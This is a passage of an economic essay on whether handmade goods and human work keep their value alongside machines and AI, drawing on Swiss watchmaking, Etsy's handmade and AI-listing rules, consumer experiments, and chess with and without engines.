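Demand seems to have depended more on how people lived than on how much they could spend. Japan was far richer in 2020 than in the 1950s, when households routinely bought many of these things. Weak incomes may still explain part of the fall, as a defender of the employment claim could argue, because much of it came after Japan's long boom ended around 1990.

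Foreign customers have helped some trades. Foundries in Iwate sell cast-iron teapots in Europe and China, and cooks around the world buy knives from Sakai. Japan had about 37 million foreign visitors in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2013, and some workshops now also earn money from tours and classes. The 2020 figures predate the tourist boom that followed the pandemic. Even so, output would have to grow sixfold to return to its peak, and tourists are more likely to buy a knife or a teacup than a formal kimono or an altar.

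### Endangered crafts in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of Japan's law, but a charity called Heritage Crafts keeps a Red List of crafts that may die out. The charity assesses whether enough people have the skills for each craft, and are passing them on, for the craft to continue. Pottery can therefore be safe as a craft even if most potters earn very little.

The 2025 edition assessed 285 crafts and found 72 critically endangered and another 93 endangered. The first edition, in 2017, found 17 of 169 crafts critically endangered. Some of that increase must come from more thorough searching, since researchers looking for unlisted crafts will tend to find rare ones. The few extinct crafts include gold beating and the making of hand-stitched cricket balls, lacrosse sticks and mouth-blown sheet glass.

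Heritage Crafts lists cheap competition among the causes of decline, along with the rising cost of energy, materials and workshop space. But a craft can also die out while it still has customers. Many of the remaining makers are near retirement and work alone, and they lose hours of paid work if they train an apprentice, who may then leave. Colleges have closed courses, and few young people can afford to learn for years on almost no income.

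A craft with so few makers can also recover quickly. The 2017 list classed sieve and riddle making as extinct because the last person making them by hand had retired. The publicity led a man in Somerset to take up the craft, and the next edition reclassified it as critically endangered.

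## Swiss mechanical watches after quartz

Japan's traditional crafts kept their prestige but lost four-fifths of their workers. Swiss watchmaking also lost about two-thirds of its jobs after quartz watches arrived, but it has since regained more than half of those it lost. It is probably the best-known case of an old technology recovering after a newer one served its main purpose better and for less money.

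### Why quartz watches are more accurate and cheaper

A watch keeps time by counting the beats of something that moves at a steady rate. In a mechanical watch, a coiled spring drives a train of gears, and a small wheel called the balance swings back and forth, letting the gears advance one step at each swing. Most modern balances beat six to eight times a second. Knocks, gravity, temperature and ageing oil disturb the rate, so even a good mechanical watch may gain or lose about five seconds a day.

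The battery in a quartz watch makes a sliver of crystal vibrate 32,768 times a second. A circuit halves that rate 15 times to get exactly one pulse a second, which moves the hand. The crystal is tiny and stiff, so wrist movements hardly affect it. An ordinary quartz watch drifts by about 15 seconds a month, or half a second a day, which is a tenth as much as a good mechanical watch.

A quartz watch is also much easier to make than a mechanical one. A mechanical movement, the working part of the watch, usually has more than a hundred components, and someone has to adjust it to run at the right rate. A quartz movement has fewer moving parts, and factories make crystals and circuits in huge batches. Swiss engineers in Neuchâtel had a quartz wristwatch working in 1967, according to Commoncog, and the first one on sale, Seiko's Astron of 1969, cost about as much as a small car. Quartz seriously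 threatened Swiss jobs only when circuits became cheap in the 1970s.

### Jobs lost and regained

| | Jobs in the Swiss watch industry |
|---|---|
| 1970 | about 90,000 |
| Mid-1980s | a little over 30,000 |
| September 2025 | 64,807 |

The two older figures are the round numbers the industry usually gives. *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013) likewise cites an estimate that two-thirds of the jobs had gone by 1983. The latest figure comes from the employers' association, as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*. By these figures, the industry has regained a little under 60 per cent of the jobs it lost.

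Quartz was one of several causes of the losses. Watches by SJX's *State of the Industry* (2026) points out that the Swiss franc soared after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in 1971, which made Swiss watches more expensive abroad. Japanese companies were also gaining customers with both mechanical and quartz watches. Some of the jobs would probably have been lost even without quartz.

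The recovery came too late for most of the people who lost their jobs. An assembler laid off at 45 in 1977 would have turned 65 in 1997, when employment was still far below its old level. Some of the new jobs are also outside production. The Swiss Watch Industry Employers’ Association's 2024 census counted 46,493 production workers and about 19,000 other employees, most of them administrative staff (summarised in Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry, *Swiss Watch Industry Employers’ Association*, 2025).

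Switzerland exports about 95 per cent of the watches it makes. The watch industry's 65,000 jobs therefore depend on customers all over the world, and not every country could rebuild an industry this way.

### How makers changed what a watch was for

Raffaelli's *Technology Reemergence* (2019, *Administrative Science Quarterly*) tries to explain the revival. It defines technology reemergence as strong and lasting new demand for an old technology after a newer one has become the standard. The research covers 1970 to 2008 and draws on industry interviews and archives, including companies' marketing. In the earlier working paper, Raffaelli reports that the Swiss share of world watch exports by value fell from 55 per cent to about 30 per cent in a decade, and had returned to 55 per cent by 2008.

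In Raffaelli's account, makers sold the watch first as a precision instrument, then as a fashion accessory and finally as a luxury. The change to fashion came with the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, which people bought in several colours to go with their clothes. The change to luxury brought back the mechanical movement. Quartz had made accurate watches cheap, so makers asked buyers to judge a watch by its history, its intricacy and the skill of its builders, which meant that one that lost five seconds a day could be considered better than one that lost half a second.

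Raffaelli identifies three things that helped this new standard take hold: leaders who championed it, claims about what Swiss watchmakers stood for, and the way companies talked about their products. Companies tied their watches to the past, described the mechanism in metaphors, and presented it as valuable in itself. Jean-Claude Biver, who bought the dormant Blancpain name with a partner in the early 1980s, advertised that the firm had never made a quartz watch since 1735 and never would. Nicolas Hayek, whose company made the Swatch, insisted that the Swiss must not give up the cheap end of the market. By the late 1990s, Biver was crediting quartz with saving the Swiss industry, and Hayek spoke lovingly of mechanical movements.

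The account is persuasive about what the makers did, but it covers a single industry, which Raffaelli studied because it had recovered, so it can't show how often the same approach fails. Marketing material also records only what companies told buyers, who may have had other reasons to pay. Japan's lacquer and kimono makers could also advertise their history and skill, but their sales still collapsed. Watchmakers had the advantage that people can wear a mechanical watch every day, just as they would a quartz one, while kimonos are mostly worn on special occasions.

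### Fewer watches at higher prices

The figures below come from the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025) and from the Federation's 2025 results, as reported in HoroStat's *Swiss Watch Export Statistics (Full Digest)* (2026). Nearly all electronic watches are quartz. Prices are export prices, which exclude the shop's margin.

| | Mechanical, 2018 | Mechanical, 2025 | Electronic, 2018 | Electronic, 2025 |
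|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches exported | 7.5 million | 5.2 million | 16.2 million | 9.4 million |
| Value (CHF) | 16.3 billion | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Average price (CHF) | 2,172 | 4,011 | 222 | 373 |

In 2025 mechanical watches made up 36 per cent of the watches exported and 86 per cent of their value. The number of mechanical watches fell by 31 per cent in seven years while their average price rose by 85 per cent, so the revival no longer means more watches. Electronic watches did even worse, partly because the Apple Watch and its rivals do things that a cheap Swiss watch can't.

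The average export price across both types reached CHF 1,672 in 2025. That was 133 per cent more than in 2016, according to a Deloitte analysis reported in *Swiss Watch Industry 2026* (Faurote, 2026). Switzerland exported 28.1 million watches in 2015, almost twice as many as in 2025.

Total exports, including parts and clocks, fell 1.7 per cent in 2025 to CHF 25.6 billion. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* attributes the fall to American tariffs, weak Chinese demand, a strong franc and expensive gold. Exports were still slightly down in the first half of 2026, but October was the fifth consecutive month of growth. La Télé's *Les exportations horlogères suisses progressent de 9,1 % en octobre* (2026) reports a total of CHF 22 billion for the first ten months, up 3.4 per cent on a year earlier. A jump in sales to the United States helped, though it looks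 large mainly because tariffs had depressed sales there in late 2025.

The move towards fewer, more expensive watches paused in 2026. From January to September, the number of watches exported rose 5.5 per cent and their value rose 2.8 per cent, so the average price fell by between 2 and 3 per cent. According to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026*, most of the extra volume in those six months came from mechanical watches with an export price below CHF 500.

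A small number of watches still bring in most of the money. In 2025 Switzerland exported 1.87 million watches with an export price above CHF 3,000, which made up 13 per cent of the total number and 80 per cent of the value. Morgan Stanley estimates that watches priced above CHF 50,000 were 1.4 per cent of units and 37 per cent of value, according to Revolution's *What we can learn from Morgan Stanley’s Ninth Annual Swiss Watch Report*. That is about 204,000 watches bringing in CHF 9 billion, an average of CHF 44,000 each, so the CHF 50,000 threshold is presumably a shop price.

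Sales are just as concentrated among brands. Four of about 450 Swiss brands, Rolex, Cartier, Audemars Piguet and Omega, took 55 per cent of sales in 2025. Rolex alone took about a third, with roughly 1.15 million watches, equal to 8 per cent of the number exported.

### How much of a luxury watch is handmade

Machines make most of the parts of a modern luxury movement. Computer-controlled cutters shape the plates and bridges that hold the gears, and automatic lathes turn the screws and axles. People do more of the assembly and adjustment, at least at expensive brands. But a mechanical watch does not need much handwork. Machines assemble the entire movement of the Sistem51, a mechanical watch Swatch has sold since 2013.

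Employment figures provide a rough upper limit on the labour in an average Swiss mechanical watch. Switzerland exported 5.4 million mechanical watches in 2024. If its 46,493 production workers had made nothing else, each would have made about 116 that year, or one in just under two working days, including the parts, case, dial and assembly. The true average is probably lower because the same workers also made about ten million electronic watches, though the estimate leaves out labour on parts made abroad. A few high-end makers spend far longer on each watch.

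Much of that extra time goes into finishing. A finisher files a bevel along the edge of each bridge, polishes it until it reflects light evenly, and may do the same for screws and wheels. Polishing the tips on which the wheels turn reduces friction, but most finishing is decoration that doesn't improve timekeeping. Collectors look for sharp inward corners as proof of handwork, because a spinning cutter leaves them rounded and a person has to finish them by hand. Hammer marks were similar proof on the Guild of Handicraft's silver until Liberty's suppliers learned to stamp them.

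The anthropologist Hervé Munz interviewed more than 150 watchmakers in the Swiss Jura and found that brands were reluctant to talk about their machines. In Swissinfo's *What makes modern luxury watchmaking tick?*, Munz describes a well-known high-end brand whose output grew from about 3,000 watches a year in 1992 to more than 40,000. Only a few artisans could once build a tourbillon, a rotating cage designed to even out the effect of gravity on the balance. Automation has since made tourbillons common, but advertisements still present them as rare. The "Swiss made" label doesn't show whether a watch was made by hand, because it certifies only where companies do the work.

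### Whether buyers pay for handwork, brand or scarcity

Rolex is the best evidence that handwork explains only part of the price of a Swiss watch. It makes more than a million watches a year, too many to make mostly by hand, and they sell for about CHF 14,000 on average. They aren't rare in absolute terms either, though Rolex can still keep supply below demand. Cartier is a clearer case of people paying for a name and a design. It sells about 695,000 watches a year, and its steel Tank Must costs CHF 3,150 with a quartz movement.

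Among small independent makers, handwork probably counts for more. Biver and his son Pierre now run a company that will make about 100 watches in 2026, with prices of up to CHF 500,000. Pierre Biver says in Swissinfo's *High-end boom masks Swiss watch industry polarisation* (2026) that capacity, not demand, limits their sales. In June a watch by another independent, F.P. Journe, sold at auction for $13.9 million. Such watches combine careful handwork with a famous name and very small output, so nobody can tell from their prices which of the three the buyer wanted. Experiments can separate the effect of exclusivity from that of handwork.

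Some buyers may like the gears and springs themselves, which would help explain why mechanical watches under CHF 500 have been selling well. But that preference gives a maker no reason to hire people if robots can assemble the gears. Mechanical watches' share of export value is therefore a poor measure of demand for human craft.

### What watchmakers gained from the revival

Much of the money goes to brand owners. Morgan Stanley estimates that the brands made about CHF 7.9 billion in operating profit in 2025, or roughly CHF 122,000 for every job in the Swiss industry. Rolex, Patek Philippe, Audemars Piguet and Richard Mille, all privately owned, earned about 76 per cent of it.

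Growth at the top of the market creates few jobs at the firms that make parts, because their work depends largely on how many watches the industry produces. In Deloitte's survey of 42 supplier executives, 43 per cent called the long fall in export volumes a major structural risk. Total employment fell by 835 in the year to September 2025, and would probably have fallen further without state subsidies for shorter working hours. Jobs grew by 3 per cent in Geneva but fell by 3 to 4 per cent in Vaud, Neuchâtel and Jura, where many suppliers are based. Job losses continued in the first half of 2026, even though the industry exported more watches.

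The revival also disappointed many people it drew into the trade. Munz says that brands and schools sold young people an image of a valuable craft, and that many felt "a little cheated" by the work they found. Engineers had designed much of the skill out of production, leaving simple steps to operators with little training. Some new parts, such as those made of silicon, have to be replaced rather than repaired when they break, so a trained watchmaker has less to repair. It was not unusual for young watchmakers to leave within a few years of graduating, while the industry was more successful than ever.

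## Handmade goods today: Etsy's sellers and experiments with buyers

The price of a Swiss watch reflects brand and scarcity as well as handwork, so it can't show how much buyers care that a person made it. Etsy, an online marketplace founded in Brooklyn in 2005, gives a better idea of what ordinary people spend on craft, because most of its sellers are unknown and work alone. In experiments, researchers have also shown people the same product with different accounts of who made it. People often prefer the product when told a person made it, but they are poor at recognising human work in blind tests.

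### What Etsy's sellers earn

Buyers spent $10.46 billion on Etsy in 2025, according to Etsy's annual report. At the end of the year, the marketplace had 5.6 million active sellers and 86.5 million active buyers (people who had bought something in the previous twelve months). Sales averaged about $1,870 per active seller.

Sellers don't keep all of that. *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Etsy's own revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $692.5 million on sales of $2.65 billion. That is 26 per cent of sales, though some of it pays for optional services such as advertising and postage labels. At that rate, the average seller would have about $1,380 left to cover materials and a year's work.

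The average is also a poor guide to any particular shop. Etsy's sellers range from hobbyists to professional merchants, and the company reports that its top buyers and sellers account for most sales. If, for example, a tenth of the sellers made 60 per cent of the sales, they would average about $11,200 each, and everyone else about $830.

Etsy's total sales of $10.46 billion could pay only about 260,000 makers $40,000 a year, or one for every 21 current sellers, even with nothing deducted for materials, postage or fees. Some of those sales are of vintage items and craft supplies rather than handmade goods.

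In October 2024 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,402 Etsy sellers in six countries. For 29 per cent, their creative business, on Etsy and elsewhere, was their sole occupation, and 38 per cent used income from it for household expenses such as rent and food. On average, the business supplied 11 per cent of household income (Etsy, 2025). If that average covers everyone surveyed, few sellers can be living on craft alone. Even if the other 71 per cent had earned nothing from their business, those with no other occupation would have got only about 38 per cent of their household income from it on average. The rest presumably came from a partner, a pension or savings. Most sellers therefore seem to have the kind of outside income that let amateurs undercut Ashbee's guildsmen. They also spend only about half of their business time making and designing things, and the rest on administration.

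Spending is concentrated among a few customers. About 7 per cent of active buyers spent at least $200 and bought on six or more days in 2025. They accounted for about 40 per cent of sales, spending roughly $710 each, while the other buyers averaged about $78. Half of all buyers bought on only one day that year.

### How Etsy's definition of handmade widened

Etsy at first expected sellers of new goods to make them by hand. In 2013 it began to let them hire staff and use outside manufacturers for their own designs. It still allows both (Sataua, 2026, *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise*), but it bans most reselling of goods that the seller neither made nor designed.

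In 2024 Etsy replaced its idea of handmade with four kinds of human involvement. Sellers must have made, designed, sourced or handpicked what they sell, according to Marketing Dive. Entrepreneur reports that the "designed by" category includes AI-generated art if the seller wrote the prompt. A seller could therefore type a description into an image generator, have a printing firm put the result on a mug, and count as the mug's designer.

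Kruti Patel Goyal, who became Etsy's chief executive in January 2026, has defended this openness to new methods. Value Added Resource's *Incoming Etsy CEO Says AI Will Help Sellers* reports that she compared using AI to using a loom instead of weaving or knitting by hand. But looms vary widely in how much work they leave to the weaver. A power loom does most of the weaving, and an image generator likewise does most of the drawing.

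Etsy tightened its rules in 2026. From August, according to the trade blog EcomCrew's *Etsy calls itself human centered*, items made from purchased templates or licensed clipart no longer qualified as handmade. On 22 October the company announced further changes, which Rijo (2026), in *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*, sets out:

- Sellers must include at least one unaltered photo of the actual item against a real background.
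- Bots may not create listings without human involvement.
- Sellers may not use AI to create patterns, recipes or similar guides, and must show a real result made from the instructions.
- As before, sellers must disclose when they use AI to create an item.

Etsy ruled out AI creation altogether only for patterns and recipes. This rule mainly protects buyers from instructions that don't work, such as a faulty crochet pattern that wastes hours of their time. Sellers can still offer AI-designed prints if they disclose the AI, even though buyers might care much more about who made a print than about who wrote a pattern or recipe.

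*Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves* (Foley, 2026) reported in November that some artists were filling social media with farewell messages over the company's AI policy. It is too early to tell from Etsy's accounts how many closed their shops.

Etsy's sales fell 4 per cent in 2025, and its number of buyers had declined from a peak of about 93 million in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, sales were 9 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the number of active buyers rose for the first time in two years. The October rules can't have caused these increases, because Etsy announced them three weeks after the quarter ended. The August change might have helped a little, but so might better search results or more advertising.

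### Why provenance is hard to police

Andrei Hagiu, who studies online platforms at Boston University, told Sataua that "handmade" is "hard to define precisely and even harder to verify at scale". One seller carves a toy from a block of wood, another glues together parts from a supplier, and another sends a drawing to a factory. The three toys may look the same in a photo, and a buyer may be happy with any of them.

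Etsy's new photo rule doesn't solve this problem. A real photo shows that an object exists and looks roughly as advertised, but a reseller can photograph a factory mug as easily as a potter can photograph a handmade one. The rule also has exceptions for digital products, print-on-demand goods and customised items, according to Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026).

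Videos of people at work are better evidence. Josh Silverman, then Etsy's chief executive, told Axios (2024) that every seller should post one. But the piece in the video might not be the one the customer gets, and AI can now produce convincing footage.

Buyers have good reason to be wary. One told Sataua about paying $4.38 for picnic table plans that turned out to be for a different table and were free on a trade group's website. The listing's photo belonged to another company. The seller gave a refund, but the listing was still up about a year and a half later. The buyer had once trusted Etsy enough to get a wedding ring there, but now says there is very little they would buy on the site.

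Fakes also hurt honest sellers. Suppose a buyer would pay £40 for a bowl if a potter made it and £15 if a machine did. If the buyer suspects half the bowls advertised as handmade are fakes, a bowl is worth about £27.50 to them. A potter who needs £30 a bowl then has to stop selling, while someone reselling factory bowls can carry on. As potters leave, a larger share of the remaining bowls are fakes, so buyers offer even less and more potters leave. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

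Etsy's decline after 2023 fits this story. Wahba reports that many sellers left after complaining that AI-assisted listings outranked and undercut theirs. But the decline isn't strong evidence, because shoppers were also short of money and cheap rivals such as Temu were growing fast.

### Why people like handmade things

The marketing researchers Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer published the first systematic experiments on the handmade effect in 2015. They varied whether participants believed a product was handmade or machine-made, and found in four studies that people were more attracted to products they thought were handmade.

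People might prefer handmade things because they expect better quality or admire the effort. The researchers tested these explanations, along with uniqueness, authenticity and the maker's pride, but none fully accounted for the preference. Much of it came from a feeling that handmade products symbolically "contain love".

If that is right, the effect should be stronger when the buyer wants to express love, and it was. People shopping for a gift were more eager to buy the handmade version for someone they loved, but not for a more distant acquaintance. They would also pay more for a handmade gift when they wanted it to convey love than when they just wanted the best-performing product.

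The results suggest that handwork alone may not be enough to make buyers pay extra. A tourist who knew that the potters in the invented souvenir town were bored might not pay more for their handmade mugs. A company that hired thousands of people to make mugs by hand could have the same problem, because customers might doubt that the workers put much love into the job.

Gifts are also only part of the market. In 2025 surveys, about 29 per cent of Etsy's buyers said they had looked for a gift on their most recent visit, and 45 per cent said they had gone to the site for a particular item or need. People have less reason to care about a loving maker when they are buying a colleague's leaving present or a replacement doormat, though they can still like the idea when they buy for themselves.

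Armin Granulo, Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni studied a related preference, for products made by people over products made by robots. In 2021, they reported that it is stronger for symbolic products, which express something about the owner's personality or beliefs, than for products people buy mainly for their function. They attribute this to people wanting symbolic possessions to be unique and associating human work with uniqueness.

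This helps to explain why handweaving survived better in patterned saris than in plain cotton. But robots and AI can also make every item different, so they could supply buyers who want a mug that nobody else has. Buyers who want a mug that someone made with love would accept a machine-made one only if they were deceived about its origin. The gift experiments suggest that love matters separately from uniqueness, but how much each matters probably varies by product.

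### When people prefer the machine-made version

The handmade effect can also reverse. *The negative handmade effect* (Song, He and Jiang, 2023) reports four studies comparing people who felt in control of their lives with people whose sense of control was under threat. Those who felt in control liked handmade products better than regular ones, but those who felt a loss of control liked them less. The reversal appeared in imagined shopping scenarios and in a study with real bids.

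Song and colleagues think this happens because a handmade product still seems to belong partly to its maker. That usually doesn't make it less appealing. In one of their pilot studies, people's opinion of handmade products depended on how much love they saw in them, not on how much they felt the product would be theirs. But people who feel powerless look for things they can control, and a product that seems entirely their own gives them a greater sense of control. The negative effect weakened when buyers could customise the handmade product.

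Custom and made-to-order goods make up about 30 per cent of Etsy's sales, so many of its sellers may already benefit from this. When an artist engraves a customer's words on a ring, the ring's story includes the customer as well as the maker.

The finding could matter for the employment claim, because if losing work to AI left many people feeling powerless, they might become less interested in handmade goods just when displaced workers needed customers. This is speculative, since feeling a loss of control while shopping is very different from being unemployed for months. But it is a reason not to assume that people's taste for handmade goods will stay the same as the economy changes.

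### How much exclusivity is worth

Imas argues that people also pay for human work because they enjoy having things other people want and can't get. He and Kristof Madarasz told participants that a randomly chosen group would have no chance to get a product. Participants' willingness to pay for it roughly doubled, though the product was the same.

The experimenters chose at random whom to exclude, so participants couldn't take the exclusion as a sign of quality, as customers might when a shop sells out of a jacket. The participants were also anonymous, so they couldn't use the product to impress anyone. The remaining explanation is that people enjoy having something that others are denied.

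This alone is no reason to hire craftspeople, because a company can make only a thousand trainers by machine and sell them as exclusive.

Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI the description said was involved and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent and of AI-generated prints by 21 per cent. Imas thinks the difference arises because AI work seems reproducible no matter how few copies the seller promises to make.

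Suppose people would pay $50 for either print if there were many copies. As the only copy, the human-made print would fetch 44 per cent more, or $72, and the AI print 21 per cent more, or $60.50. The $11.50 difference arises because exclusivity adds more value when a person made the picture. The experiment may also have found that people would pay more for the human-made print when there were many copies, but these percentages don't include that separate premium.

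Exclusivity also limits how much a maker can sell. An artist who could sell two copies at the ordinary price would earn more that way than by selling one at a 44 per cent premium. Restricting a print to one copy pays only if a second was unlikely to sell, or if the price rises much further. A potter has to make every bowl separately anyway, and so gives up less by making each one different.

This result is in some tension with the work by Song and colleagues, who list a "sold out" sign among the everyday things that make shoppers feel a loss of control. A craft seller who advertises how few pieces are left may please the people who get one and put off those who miss out. In the experiments by Imas and Madarasz, bidders still had a chance of getting the item.

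Imas bases an argument about the whole economy on these experiments. On the narrower question of what craft buyers will pay, they are good evidence that exclusivity adds value and that AI involvement reduces it. But art prints are a favourable case, because people already expect to pay for an artist's name and a limited edition, and they might not bid 44 per cent more for a one-of-a-kind soup bowl.

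### What people say and what they pay

Shoppers express strong support for human makers. In Etsy's surveys, 82 per cent of buyers believed the site let them buy from and support real people, and 85 per cent thought shopping there supported small businesses. Yet the average buyer spent only $121 there in 2025. These findings are compatible, because a buyer may sincerely want to support makers but need few of their goods.

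People tend to overstate what they would pay in a hypothetical purchase because they don't have to hand over any money. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt pooled 77 studies in 2020 and found that hypothetical willingness to pay was about 21 per cent higher than real willingness to pay.

If people exaggerated what they would pay for everything by the same percentage, the percentage premium for handmade goods wouldn't change. Suppose someone would really pay £20 for a factory scarf and £22 for a handmade one, a premium of 10 per cent. Adding 21 per cent to both prices gives £24.20 and £26.62, and the premium is still 10 per cent. But if they exaggerate only the handmade price, the premium appears to be 33 per cent. Some exaggeration of this kind is likely, because buying from a small maker sounds like the more admirable choice.

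The purchase intentions in the gift study are therefore weaker evidence than the bids for art prints or the real bids in the study by Song and colleagues. Bids are limited too, because people in an experiment look at one or two products and have just read how they were made. A shopper scrolling through the more than 100 million items on Etsy has to notice the maker first, and can see a cheaper version a few pictures away.

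### Blind tests of AI art and writing

AI does very well in blind tests, where people judge a work without being told who made it. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known English-language poets, along with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants correctly identified the author as human or AI 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

In a second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 696 people to rate poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They told one group that the poems were by humans, told another that they were by AI, and told a third nothing about who wrote them. The group told nothing tended to rate the AI poems higher. The group told that the poems were by AI gave lower ratings, even to poems by the real poets. One likely reason the AI poems did well is that they were simpler, and readers with little experience of poetry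 saw the difficulty of the human poems as a fault.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a similar test with 50 pictures, also in 2024. About 11,000 people took part, and the median participant classified 60 per cent of the pictures correctly. The most popular picture was by AI. Alexander had left out images with obvious signs of AI, so the test shows how good AI art looks after a person has chosen the best of it, as a careful seller would.

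Expert readers are harder to please, but they too sometimes prefer AI work. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human versions. The researchers then trained a model further on each author's books, at a typical cost of $81 per author. Readers with the same kind of training preferred these AI versions, both for how well they matched the author's style and for the quality of the writing. All of these tests used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

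People can like an AI poem better in a blind test and later pay more for a human one without being inconsistent. Most parents would rate a stranger's painting above their child's if they didn't know who had painted either, and would still put their child's on the fridge. The tests show that human artists can't rely on buyers to tell their work from an AI's.

AI might make human work seem better by comparison. In 2023, C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar published six experiments with 2,965 participants. Participants thought less of art labelled as AI-made, even when they couldn't distinguish it from human art, and judged human-labelled art more creative after comparing it with AI-labelled art. A painter whose work hangs beside labelled AI pictures could benefit from the contrast, though the experiments don't show that the painter would sell more.

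### What happened to artists' sales

For artists who sell images for everyday commercial use, any such gain seems small compared with the new competition from AI. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam (2025) studied a large online image marketplace before and after it admitted AI images. The number of images for sale rose sharply and buyers benefited from more choice, but AI images crowded out artists who worked without AI. Many customers of such sites need a picture for a website or presentation, so they have little reason to care who made it.

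Surveys of artists suggest similar losses. When Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in January 2024, 26 per cent of the illustrators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportion could have been lower, but AI images have improved a great deal since then.

Sataua mentions an Etsy artist who told NBC News in 2024 that AI-made pet portraits appeared above hers in search results and sold for a fraction of her price. Pet portraits should be a better product for human artists, because owners love the animals and often give the pictures as gifts. But some buyers may not have realised they were choosing between a person and a machine. Others may have decided that a cheap picture of their own dog was enough, because the picture mattered to them mostly for showing their dog.

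Human musicians have fared better so far. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of the music it received each day but only about 0.5 per cent of listening. This partly reflects loyalty to human musicians. But most new tracks get few listeners whoever makes them, and Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. Its figures therefore come from a platform that can identify AI work and chooses not to promote it, which is harder to do with physical goods such as mugs.

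### Human-made labels

Several organisations now offer labels for human work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched its "Human Authored" certification in January 2025. Writers register a book and declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as checking spelling. Another scheme, Not By AI, lets people display its badge if they estimate that at least 90 per cent of their content is human work. Both schemes depend mainly on their users' honesty.

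Etsy's disclosure rule takes the opposite approach by asking sellers to identify AI work. Sellers who comply may lose customers, since people tend to value work less when they know AI made it, and dishonest sellers can stay silent and charge the price of human work. Labels for human work have a similar weakness, because anyone who expects a higher price from the label has a reason to claim it falsely. Neither kind of label works without some chance that people who lie will be caught.

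In a 2025 survey for Deezer of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80 per cent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music. There is much less evidence that a human-made label changes what people buy. The art print experiment comes closest, but its participants had no particular reason to doubt what the researchers told them. Shoppers have to come across a label and then decide whether to believe it, and few shoppers in India come across the Handloom Mark.

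A straightforward test would be to show shoppers the same book or bowl, randomly with or without the certification label, and count sales. It would need to run long enough to show whether buyers still notice the label once it becomes familiar. It would also need a version with only the seller's own claim that the item is handmade, to show whether certification adds anything.

Hagiu proposes that Etsy separate permission to sell from certification. Anyone who followed the basic rules could then open a shop, and only makers who wanted the certificate would have to prove how they worked. This would be cheaper than investigating nearly six million sellers, and buyers who cared about provenance could look for the certificate.

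Certification would still be expensive for small makers. If checking a workshop cost $200 a year, an average Etsy seller would pay almost 11 per cent of their sales for the certificate, while a jeweller who sold $50,000 worth of rings would pay 0.4 per cent.

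## Chess with engines banned and with engines allowed

A chess player often can't tell whether a person chose the opponent's last move, just as an Etsy buyer often can't tell whether a person made a mug. A free engine (a program that plays or analyses chess) on an ordinary phone can find better moves than the world champion. In response, websites where people play chess and face-to-face (over-the-board) tournaments ban engines during games, while the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), whose players have days to think about each move, allows them.

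Comparing the two kinds of chess is close to a natural experiment, because the pieces move the same way in both and players have access to the same engines. The comparison is imperfect because correspondence chess was always much less popular, and online play would probably have drawn people away from it anyway. But the games themselves end very differently. People win and lose millions of times a day online, where engines are banned, while almost every top correspondence game, where they are allowed, is now a draw.

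### How many people play

Chess.com, the largest site for playing chess, opened in 2007. The membership figures below come from its pages *Chess Stats* and *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026).

| | Registered accounts |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 million |
| 2014 | 10 million |
| December 2022 | 100 million |
| September 2025 | 225 million |
| February 2026 | 250 million |

The number of accounts overstates the number of players, because one person can open several and abandoned accounts still count. According to *The Board Report* (2026), Chess.com's summary of the first quarter of 2026, an average of 9.7 million people used the site each day, less than 4 per cent of the membership.

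The daily figure misses people who play only at weekends, so the number of players is somewhere in between. TarjeiJS's *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* reports that in mid-2025 Chess.com was closing more than 100,000 accounts a month for cheating, or 0.3 per cent of monthly active users. That implies more than 30 million active accounts in a month. European law requires the company to estimate how many individuals use the site, including those who haven't registered. *Compliance With The European Union Digital Services Act* (2026) gives a monthly average of about 9.5 million in the EU, roughly 2 per cent of the population.

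Members played 2.6 billion games in the first quarter of 2026, 14.5 per cent more than in the first quarter of 2025. That is about 870 million a month. *How AI Transformed Chess*, a timeline on a personal website, gives more than 850 million for January 2023, a record at the time. The number of accounts has grown two and a half times since the end of 2022, but an average month now has only about as many games as that record month.

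Chess federations have grown much less. The American and German federations each have roughly 100,000 members, and German membership has stayed between about 80,000 and 100,000 since the 1990s. FIDE, the international federation, has far more rated players than it used to, but *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* notes that it lowered the minimum rating for its list from 2200 to 1500, which let in many weaker players. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* uses two measures that don't depend on that minimum: the number of new grandmasters each year and the number of players at the Chess Olympiad, a contest between national teams. Both rose from 1970 onwards. Serious over-the-board chess therefore survived the engines comfortably, but most of the people who took up chess online never joined a club.

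### What caused the growth

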